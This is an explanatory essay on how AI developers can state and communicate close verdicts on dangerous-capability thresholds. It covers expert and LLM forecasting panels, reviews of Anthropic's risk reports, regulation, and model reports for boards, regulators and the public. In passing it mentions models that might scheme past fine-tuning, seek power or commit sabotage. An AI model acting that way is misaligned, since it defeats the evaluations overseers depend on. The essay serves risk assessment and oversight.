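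A small network shows how much a shared cause can affect a verdict. Suppose evaluators start at even odds that a model has a dangerous ability, and the model then scores low on two tests. A model without the ability always scores low. A model with it scores low on a given test 10 percent of the time if the testers have drawn out its full ability, and 90 percent of the time if they haven't. There is a 10 percent chance that they haven't.

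If two tests each missed a dangerous model 18 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would miss it about 3 percent of the time. If neither test found the ability, the likelihood that the model has it would fall from 50 percent to about 3 percent. But poor elicitation can make both tests miss the ability. With a 10 percent chance of poor elicitation, both tests miss it 9 percent of the time, and the likelihood falls only to about 8 percent. With a 30 percent chance, the likelihood falls only to 20 percent.

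A developer that rules out a crossing when its probability is below 5 percent would publish "not crossed" in the first case and "cannot rule out" in the other two, even though the test scores are identical. To use the network, evaluators have to write down a probability of poor elicitation, which others can then dispute, but the network can't determine what that probability is.

### Language models as the panel

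Someone still has to supply the probabilities. A few come directly from data, such as the probability that a model beat a set score on a test. Others are forecasts about people, such as the probability that executives would follow the shutdown plan when it was costing them money.

Barrett and colleagues made the forecasts by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They stopped when the spread of the answers (their standard deviation) fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. In the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose answers had stayed stable.

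They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters, although the humans sometimes had six months more information. They then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in the cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 percent, and gave 19 percent to the eighth, that a model might scheme its way past fine-tuning. Across ten runs, the answers varied by only 4 to 7 points.

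The method is cheap to run and repeatable, and outsiders can inspect every step, but repeatable answers can still be inaccurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. The seven answers were within 11 points of one another even though they concerned quite different flaws, which may show that the model tends to answer "about two thirds." The weighting rewards stubbornness as well as good judgment. Even the comparison with Metaculus is less impressive than it sounds, because the panel gave less extreme probabilities, and a forecaster can be well calibrated by staying near the average on every question.

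The panel's forecast was more often wrong when its members disagreed more, though the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). If the finding holds up, the spread of a panel's answers is a rough measure of confidence, which could be useful for panels of newer models or of people.

The *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking. Excluding a few cases where the grading failed to run, no environment scored above 18. The scores may help staff decide which environments to look at first. But nobody has shown how often an environment that scores 18 encourages power-seeking, so a reader can't treat 18 as a low probability.

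### Asking human experts properly

Structured expert elicitation is the slower alternative. The organizers first turn the threshold into a question with only one reading. "Does the model significantly help novices?" is too vague, but "Would at least twice as many novices complete these three tasks with the model as without it?" might be precise enough. Each expert then privately writes down a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, with reasons. The organizers circulate the answers without names, the experts argue about the evidence, and each expert revises their estimates in private, without having to agree with the others.

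If six experts give final estimates of 2, 3, 5, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14 percent, so the method of combining them could decide whether a model gets extra safeguards. The developer should choose the method before it sees the estimates. It should also publish the 60 percent estimate and the reason for it, because that expert may know something the others don't.

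Some forms of elicitation also test the experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which organizers include questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. They give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true answer about as often as they should, without being too wide to be useful. A developer could draw these questions from unpublished laboratory trials. If an eminent virologist is badly wrong about how many students can keep cells alive for a week, the virologist's estimates about novices should perhaps get less weight.

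Elicitation is difficult for a company that releases a model every month or two. Experts in biological weapons are scarce, many can't discuss what they know, and a careful process takes weeks. Elicitation also can't create evidence. If all six experts have seen results from the same two tests, their combined judgment only summarizes what those two tests can support.

### Keeping score

Anyone can score a probability once the truth is known. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. With enough forecasts, one can also check calibration by seeing whether events given a 30 percent chance happened about 30 percent of the time.

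Mandel and Barnes (2014) quantified the confidence stated in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and checked it against outcomes. The forecasts were well calibrated and separated events that happened from events that didn't. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Events they called "likely" happened even more often than they had said. A reader who knows that an agency is consistently underconfident can correct for this by adjusting its numbers. Nobody can do this for an AI developer, because no comparable record exists.

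Threshold verdicts are much harder to score than these forecasts. By January, an intelligence analyst who predicted a coup by December can check whether it happened. But a developer that writes "not crossed" may never learn whether it was right, because the model's ability would become clear only if somebody used it for an attack and investigators traced its help. If the developer writes "crossed" and applies strong safeguards, the absence of an attack could mean that the safeguards worked or that the verdict was wrong. And when a threshold depends on a word like "significantly", people who know everything that happened might still disagree about whether it was crossed.

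There are also too few verdicts to check calibration reliably, even if the truth about every model could somehow be learned. Suppose a developer gives each of 20 models a 5 percent likelihood of having crossed a threshold. If 5 percent is right, there is a 74 percent chance that at most one model has crossed. If the true likelihood is 15 percent, the chance of that result is still 18 percent. A developer that understated the danger threefold could therefore look well calibrated after several years of releases. Real verdicts are even less informative because successive models and tests resemble one another.

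### Forecasts that could be scored

Developers could build a record with forecasts of events that do become known. Before a trial or an outside test, the people responsible for the verdict would write down probabilities for questions such as these:

- Will novices with the model beat those without it by more than 20 percentage points in the next trial?
- Will outside testers get the model past a named score within two weeks?
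- Will better tools raise this model's score by more than 10 points within six months?
- Will the company change this verdict before its next risk report?

Before the novice laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues collected forecasts whose medians implied a benefit of 15 percentage points. The trial found no benefit on its core tasks. One miss against such an imprecise result isn't enough to judge the forecasters' reliability. But if the same people overestimated the benefit in five trials out of five, a board would have reason to adjust their sixth forecast downward.

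Confidence can also be stated as a forecast. In the first section, two models had the same 20 percent likelihood of having crossed the threshold, one after thorough testing and one after an afternoon of testing. For the well-tested model, evaluators might write that they are 80 percent sure their estimate will stay between 17 and 24 percent after another month of testing. For the other, the range might be 5 to 50 percent. From these ranges, a board can see what "high" and "low" confidence mean in practice, which is how far the verdict could still move. Readers can check such forecasts over many verdicts, since the later estimate should fall inside the stated range about four times in five.

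If evaluators use their evidence properly, new results should raise their estimates about as much as they lower them. If a developer's estimate rises after nearly every trial, its first estimates are too low, and everyone should adjust them upward.

A good record of this kind shows only that evaluators can predict test results, and the tests may still be poor proxies for harm. A developer that picks its own questions could also choose easy ones. For example, a forecaster who gives a 2 percent chance to events that almost never happen gets an excellent score. An outside body should therefore choose at least some of the questions.

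### What METR found in the staff survey

Outside reviewers can check a verdict before any such record exists. Barrett and colleagues argue that these reviewers are needed because developers who write safety cases are likely to reason toward the answer they want. They compare the developer to a defense lawyer, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor is arguing the other side.

The fullest published example is METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research. Only 16 employees answered the staff survey behind that verdict. Its key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR, the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

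Someone who thought the chance was 1 percent and someone who thought it was 45 percent therefore had to pick the same answer. Even if all 16 had picked it, the survey couldn't have supported a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage, as a structured elicitation would have done.

The survey's wording may also have pushed people toward a "no". The survey was described to employees as a main input on "ruling out" a higher safety level, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but received only summaries of the conversations.

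Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected in the summary of its original review that this counted a missing answer as a "no". One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50 percent and one unknown. METR wrote a second version of the review expecting Anthropic to correct this, but recommends that readers use the original.

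METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without such outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed. In its March review of the sabotage report for the same model, METR (2026) likewise agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents.

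This is good evidence, but it comes from the months after the release, too late for the people who most need it, such as a board deciding whether to release a model. Reviewers who had seen only what Anthropic's leadership could have seen before the release might have reached a different conclusion.

### What reviewers could see, and how sure they were

METR had much better access than an ordinary reader. For the March review, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the sabotage report. For the review of automated research, it also saw an internal review, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress, and the survey questions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. Anthropic made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive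 details.

METR graded each claim for the rigor of the analysis and the adequacy of the information, then marked whether it agreed, but it did not state its confidence as a number. It was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction. Grading each claim is more informative than giving a single overall opinion, but "agree" is as imprecise as "unlikely" and can mean 60 percent confidence or 99 percent.

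METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report has the same gap. METR wrote that one disagreement had "slightly reduced our confidence" in the conclusion that the risk was low, but did not say how confident it was before or after.

Reviewers could write down their own probability before they read the developer's. If the developer says 5 percent and three reviewers independently say 4, 6 and 20, the board knows that one informed outsider strongly disagrees. This comparison doesn't show who is right, but the board can make it before release, without waiting for an attack to reveal the truth.

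Biology has had less outside scrutiny. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. An independent review of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 had access only to the public evidence. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. But they objected that this verdict depended on subjective judgments from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

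A panel of three experts is very small for a close case. Suppose 30 percent of all qualified experts would find a model alarming if they tested it. A randomly chosen panel of three would have a 34 percent chance of including none of them, and so of agreeing unanimously that the model is not alarming. For a panel of ten, the chance is 3 percent.

The reviewers also doubted that one automated test had shown the model's full ability. In an exercise on designing RNA sequences, human participants could spend two to three hours, which the reviewers estimated was equivalent to two to ten times the model's computing budget. They asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget. That would be a cheap way to narrow the uncertainty, since running a model for longer costs far less than recruiting another virologist.

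Anthropic had given outside testers early access to the model for other risks, such as autonomy, but the reviewers found no sign that it had done so for chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio wrote in its own review of a recent Anthropic risk report that an assessor would need all the unpublished data behind the verdict and answers to follow-up questions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web covered the August report.

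The September reviewers also gave their conclusion in words. They probably couldn't say more than "unlikely" from public evidence, but with a rough probability range, readers would have known how much the missing data mattered to the reviewers.

### When the threshold moves

A record of verdicts is useful only if the threshold stays the same or the developer explains what changed. In May 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it had rewritten the CB-2 threshold. The card printed the old and new wording side by side, which made the change easy to examine.

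| | Old wording (policy version 3.1) | New wording (policy version 3.3) | A model now crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "Significantly help" to create or obtain and deploy a weapon | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, from design to deployment | Less easily |
| People it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Probably more easily |
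| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | More easily |
| Comparison | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Hard to say |

Anthropic called this a clarification of what it had always meant. It argued that the reasons in earlier cards for concluding that a model had not crossed the old threshold also applied to the new one.

Critics of the card answered that the change was a revision and that it made the threshold harder to meet. A model that can't replace a world-leading specialist might still help a capable team significantly, so a "no" under the new wording can't be used to infer the answer under the old. The critics seem right about the most important part of the definition. But the threshold is not harder to meet in every respect, because the new wording covers less destructive weapons and assumes a richer team.

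Anthropic's argument concerns models it had already cleared. Even if all those verdicts still hold after the change, later models could fall between the two definitions, helping significantly without replacing a specialist. By August, Anthropic may have had such models. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, the company's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is very close to the old wording, "significantly help", under which Anthropic might have had to write "cannot rule out" unless it could show that the weapons in question would do no more damage than COVID-19.

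"Significantly help" was vague, and the new version of the threshold names the barrier that Anthropic thinks matters most, which gives testers something definite to look for. But when the definition changes while models are approaching it, outsiders can't tell whether the verdict stayed at "not crossed" because the models fell short or because the threshold changed.

The critics had a related complaint about Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not write a new risk report for the model, reasoning that it was less capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed. But Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests, including one on RNA design. Anthropic considered those results and discounted them, perhaps correctly, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at the task that matters for a threshold.

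A developer can keep its record intact with little extra work by judging the next few models under both the old and new definitions. If Anthropic had written in May that Opus 4.8 had, say, a 4 percent chance of meeting the new CB-2 and a 25 percent chance of meeting the old one, readers could have separated the effect of the new wording from that of the new model. Nearly equal figures would have supported Anthropic's claim that it had only clarified the threshold.

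## How should a close verdict be written for a board, a regulator and the public?

The developer can write versions of a close verdict in different lengths for the board, the regulator and the public, but all three should state the same threshold, likelihood and confidence. Directors need to see how close the estimate is to the point where they would make a different decision. A regulator needs the evidence behind the developer's reasoning. Most members of the public will read a few sentences at most.

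### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their legal duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under the Code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must include:

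- a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, with the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people would use the model
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each

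The safety margin has to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation, and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Developers therefore have a reason to keep the kind of forecasting record described in the previous section. A developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator has to allow for the resulting extra uncertainty.

Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words alone. One example the Code gives is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", with no range for "unlikely". The estimate concerns harm, not whether the model has reached a capability threshold. A developer could therefore comply without telling anyone how sure it is of its threshold verdict.

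If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must give the justification and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, but it need not include the test results or the uncertainties. For three weeks after a release, the regulator might have little more than the developer's argument for it. In a close case, the developer should send the uncertainties with the interim report.

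The public is entitled to much less. Developers publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

California's law is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from a model, the results, the role of any outside evaluators and the steps they took under their own safety frameworks. A system card with this information is enough. They must also send a state agency their assessments of the risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but the public doesn't see these assessments.

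SB 53 doesn't require developers to state a level of uncertainty either. It affects wording mainly by banning "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, lawmakers exempted statements made in good faith that are reasonable under the circumstances. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

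The law defines catastrophic risk more broadly than many thresholds do. It covers a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model that falls short of a threshold for weapons that could kill thousands might still help someone kill 60. So a developer that rewrites "has not reached our threshold" as "poses no catastrophic risk" is making a much stronger claim, which its tests may not support.

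The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that New York was still considering its own law when California acted. New York has since adopted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes more detailed rules than either the Code or SB 53. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, though it includes preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

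A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each where it meets only the minimum. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all 28. Outsiders have already used the criteria this way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with them. The score measures only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test well.

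Most of the criteria concern details such as the number of questions, who graded the answers and which version of the model the testers used. Five concern interpretation, and these matter most for a close verdict. The developer should report:

- its conclusion, and how much each piece of evidence contributed to it
- what results would have changed the conclusion, and whether it registered them beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party
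- how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months
- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release
- any notable disagreements, and how it dealt with them

The sample texts in the standard are unusually concrete. In one, before testing begins, a fictional developer tells the British and American AI institutes that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is a benefit to novices of at least 30 percentage points. In another sample, three of the eight safety team members dispute the verdict, and an outside panel backs the majority two to one.

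STREAM requires confidence intervals for test scores, but not a probability that the model has reached a threshold. The invented developer simply concludes that its model has "Category 3" capabilities. Readers must reach the passage on disagreements to learn that nearly half the team had objections. A developer that follows the standard should therefore also report the probability next to the verdict.

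### What every version should contain

The rules and the experiments on readers support including six things, even in a version of 150 words.

| Element | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| The threshold's exact wording | Companies set different thresholds, and a paraphrase can be looser or stricter than the original. |
| The likelihood, in numbers and words | Readers come much closer to the intended meaning when a number stands beside the word, as Wintle and colleagues found. |
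| The confidence and its basis | ODNI requires analysts to explain the basis, and to keep confidence and likelihood in separate sentences. |
| The action taken | Under STREAM, developers must explain how the verdict affects their decisions. |
| Any dissent | STREAM covers disagreements, and ODNI tells analysts to bring significant ones to their readers' attention. |
| What would change the verdict | The EU Code requires the conditions under which the justification fails, and STREAM the results that would have changed the conclusion. |

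### An invented close case

Everything in this example is invented. A developer has tested Model D against this threshold: "The model significantly helps people with an undergraduate science degree to make and release a known biological weapon that could kill thousands." Before testing, the developer defined "significantly" as at least doubling the number of people who would succeed with the internet alone.

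In a trial with 100 people in each group, 30 succeeded at harmless stand-in tasks with the model and 20 without it. The success rate was 1.5 times as high with the model, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.9 to 2.5. An outside laboratory ran its own tests and also found some benefit, but probably less than a doubling.

Eight experts, five of them from outside the company, then privately estimated the likelihood that Model D had reached the threshold. Their estimates were 10, 15, 20, 25, 25, 30, 45 and 70 percent. The median was 25 percent, and all but the highest estimate were between 10 and 45 percent. The panel rated its confidence as moderate. The company board's policy is to add filters if the likelihood is above 1 percent and to halt development if it is above 30 percent.

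A poor report of these results might read:

> In testing with experts, we found no evidence that Model D crosses our biological risk threshold. We are moderately confident that the model is safe to release, though no evaluation can rule out every risk. As a precaution, we are launching it with our strongest safeguards yet.

"No evidence" is wrong unless "evidence" means "proof", since 50 percent more people succeeded with the model than without it. "Moderately confident that the model is safe" could refer to the model's ability, the filters or the company's general feeling. A reader could easily conclude that the chance of a crossing is 2 or 3 percent, when the panel's estimate is about ten times that. The report also leaves out the threshold, the expert who disagreed and anything that might change the verdict.

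### For the board

> There is about a 25 percent chance (unlikely) that Model D has reached our biological threshold, and about a 75 percent chance that it has not. A model reaches the threshold if it "significantly helps people with an undergraduate science degree to make and release a known biological weapon that could kill thousands." We count help as significant if it at least doubles the number of people who would succeed. Our confidence is moderate. A trial with 200 people and an outside laboratory's tests gave similar results, but both used harmless stand-ins for weapons work, and nobody has repeated the trial. Seven of our eight experts gave estimates from 10 to 45 percent. The eighth, an outside virologist, said 70 percent, because the people who followed the model's advice most closely did far better than the rest. The others think those people were simply more skilled. She is available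 to speak to you. The extra filters are on. We do not recommend halting development, but the decision is close. Two experts are above your 30 percent limit, and the average of all eight estimates is exactly 30 percent. Our 25 percent is the median, which we chose to use before we saw the estimates. A second trial, with 400 people, will finish in March. If at least twice as many people succeed with the model as without it, we expect our estimate to rise above 50 percent, and we will recommend a halt. If fewer than 1.2 times as many succeed, we expect it to fall below 10 percent. Waiting for the trial would delay the release by three months. If we release now, we can still withdraw the model later, because customers will use it only on our servers.

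The board's version covers the six elements in about 300 words and adds what only the board needs: the board's own limits, the downsides of waiting and whether the board could undo a mistake. It begins with the verdict because ODNI tells analysts to put the main message first.

The board's version gives the 25 percent chance of a crossing before the 75 percent chance of no crossing. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating only the chance of the bad outcome, since people take more risks when they hear the reassuring figure. That is a good reason to put the 25 percent first, but leaving out the 75 percent would push directors toward caution instead.

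Barrett and colleagues also advise showing confidence to executives visually, with words to clarify the picture, because many executives have little technical background. They recommend showing at least four things separately: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among experts and a numerical probability. For Model D, a simple summary could look like this:

| Factor | Model D |
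|---|---|
| Evidence | Moderate: one trial and one outside laboratory, both using stand-in tasks |
| Argument | Weakest point: whether the stand-in tasks are as hard as weapons work |
| Agreement | Seven experts between 10 and 45 percent, one at 70 percent |
| Likelihood of a crossing | 25 percent |

A director couldn't tell from a single "medium risk" rating whether to ask for more tests, a better argument or more reviewers, although the rating would be quicker to read. Barrett and colleagues count agreement as high only when people with different incentives have examined the argument.

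They also suggest curves that show how probability is spread over different outcomes. With only eight estimates, a smooth curve would imply more data than the developer has. A line from 0 to 100 percent would be more honest, with a dot for each expert's estimate and marks at the limits for filters (1 percent) and for a halt (30 percent). The directors would see that every dot is above the limit for filters and that the dots fall on both sides of the limit for a halt.

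The board could also ask for a "sentencing statement", Bloomfield and Rushby's term for a signed judgment in which an evaluator confirms that they understand the system, have actively looked for doubts and have identified evidence that could prove them wrong. The signature makes one person answerable for the wording, though it doesn't improve the evidence. The senior executive who monitors risk would be a suitable signatory, a role that the EU Code keeps separate from research and product development.

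When the developer tests the summary on its directors, it should follow Barrett and colleagues' recommendation and leave the summary's designers out of the feedback rounds, because they already know what the summary means.

### For the regulator

> We have not concluded that Model D has reached the following threshold, and we have not ruled it out: "The model significantly helps people with an undergraduate science degree to make and release a known biological weapon that could kill thousands." We read "significantly" as at least doubling the number of people who would succeed. Neither the wording nor our reading has changed since our last model. We put the likelihood at 25 percent (unlikely, which means 20 to 45 percent on the scale in US Intelligence Community Directive 203). This is the median of eight private estimates: 10, 15, 20, 25, 25, 30, 45 and 70 percent. The median for our last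 model was 8 percent. Our confidence is moderate, meaning that the evidence is credible but not well enough corroborated for a higher rating. In our trial, 30 of 100 people succeeded with the model and 20 of 100 without it (ratio 1.5, 95 percent interval 0.9 to 2.5). The panel had 12 working days to study the results. The estimate depends most on our assumption that the stand-in tasks are as hard as weapons work. If the tasks are harder than weapons work, our estimate is probably too low. The expert who answered 70 percent believes that the trial understates what a persistent attacker could do. Annex C contains her full, unedited statement and our reply. We apply every safeguard that the threshold requires. Our case for release holds only while the likelihood is 30 percent or less, which is five points above our estimate, and two of the eight estimates exceed that limit. The case also stops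 holding if our filters stop fewer than 90 percent of attacks in monthly tests, or if someone steals the model. Before the second trial began, we registered our rule for interpreting it with the national AI institute. If the model at least doubles the number of people who succeed, we expect our estimate to rise above 50 percent and will halt development. If it multiplies that number by less than 1.2, we expect our estimate to fall below 10 percent. We will send you the result within five working days. Annexes A and B contain the unredacted tasks, transcripts and outside test results.

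A regulator would probably object to the five-point margin, and the developer might have to delay the release. A vaguer report might avoid the objection, but the Code requires the developer to state the margin so that the regulator can question it.

The likelihood also affects how the developer classifies the model. The Code requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. With a 25 percent likelihood, it would be hard to justify counting this threshold as the unreached one. The developer should treat it as reached and show that Model D is below the next level.

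The text uses plain words because a regulator's senior staff may not be specialists. At a workshop that Barrett and colleagues describe, UK regulators from several industries said they had too few technical experts and struggled to recruit people with a background in AI. In the United States, fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs take government jobs. The regulator's specialists can work from the annexes.

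The Code requires the developer to update the document if one of the listed conditions occurs, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models. Each update needs a log of what changed and why.

### For the public

> **Model D has probably not reached our threshold for biological weapons, but we estimate a 25 percent chance that it has.** The threshold is that "the model significantly helps people with an undergraduate science degree to make and release a known biological weapon that could kill thousands." By "significantly", we mean that at least twice as many people would succeed. Seven of our eight experts put the chance between 10 and 45 percent, and the other put it at 70 percent. Our confidence is moderate because we have run only one trial, with harmless tasks in place of real weapons work. We are treating the model as if it has reached the threshold, so it blocks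 requests for help with dangerous biology, and will sometimes block legitimate questions too. We will publish the results of a larger trial in March. If at least twice as many people succeed with the model's help in that trial, we expect to say that it has probably reached the threshold, and we will halt development. We have left out details that could help an attacker, but the national AI institute has read them and confirms that this summary matches the full report.

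"Probably not" is natural English and covers 25 percent on Sherman Kent's old scale. The same sentence includes "one in four" for readers who would otherwise take "probably not" to mean 5 percent.

### Details too dangerous to publish

Some test details, such as which steps novices failed and how the model helped them past those steps, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving these out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, which provides a statement for the developer to publish. California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the report without redactions unless national security law requires them.

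None of this justifies hiding the likelihood, the confidence or the existence of a dissent. Publishing a likelihood of 25 percent doesn't help anyone grow a virus. It might draw attackers to the model, but announcing special biological safeguards already does that. The dissenting expert's reasons are more sensitive. If her argument depended on one laboratory technique, the public version could include only her view that the trial understates the danger, and the regulator could read the rest.

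The outside statement is useful only if it is specific. "The institute reviewed our work" might mean that someone looked at the slides for an hour. The institute should say whether it saw everything, whether the summary matches the full report and, if it is willing, what likelihood it would give.

### Incentives to reassure or stay silent

A developer that wants to sell its model has a reason to reassure readers about the model's risks, but it may also have reason to exaggerate them, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Its lawyers may prefer a phrase like "cannot rule out", which is almost impossible to prove false.

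California's ban on misleading statements could make this worse. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Companies must still publish the results of their assessments, but the law doesn't require them to state a likelihood or report dissent, so a cautious lawyer might cut both.

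That would probably be a mistake. A single event can't prove a 25 percent estimate false, but investigators could compare a public statement with the company's files. If the files contain the panel's eight answers, those answers would support "about 25 percent" but not "no evidence". Having recorded the number at the time should make it easier for the developer to show good faith. Courts may see it differently. Lawmakers could remove much of the doubt by requiring every large developer to publish a likelihood and any dissent, so that a candid company would face no more legal risk than its competitors.

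Even an honest likelihood is hard to use without knowing the developer's risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Some companies have since revised their frameworks, but the problem applies to any developer that keeps its risk tolerance private. If Model D's developer published its 25 percent likelihood but not its 30 percent limit, it could raise the limit to 50 percent after a bad trial and nobody outside would know.

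### Summaries and headlines

Anyone who shortens a verdict, including the developer's own staff, can drop a caveat or introduce an error. Anthropic's summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, gave the wrong risk rating. The simplest protection is to write every version from one record of the six elements and have a second person compare them before publication.

The developer can't control how others quote the verdict, but it can write sentences that stay true when shortened. A journalist might turn the public version into "AI model probably can't help make bioweapons, company says" or "One in four chance that AI model can help make bioweapons". Each headline gives half of the message, and neither is badly wrong. The natural headline for the poor version is "No evidence that AI model helps make bioweapons", which is false.

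People who repeat a verdict are most likely to leave out its confidence level, but a range is harder to omit. If a reporter quotes "between 10 and 45 percent", readers can see that the experts are unsure even if the report doesn't include the words "moderate confidence".

### Readers who want a yes or no

Some directors, officials and journalists will still ask for a yes or no on whether the model has crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable question, since a company either releases a model or doesn't, and under the EU Code it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

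The developer can say plainly what it is doing and give a probability that the model is dangerous. If asked whether it is treating the model as dangerous, it can answer "yes." If asked whether the model is dangerous, it can answer "probably not, but there's a one in four chance." If the questioner insists on a one-word answer to the second question, the evaluator should refuse, because "no" would report a 25 percent chance as zero.

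Rounding down to "no" also becomes more dangerous with repetition. Suppose a developer releases four models in a row, each with a 25 percent likelihood of having reached the threshold, and reports "no" each time. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one answer is wrong is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 percent. Successive models resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower, but it can't be below 25 percent.
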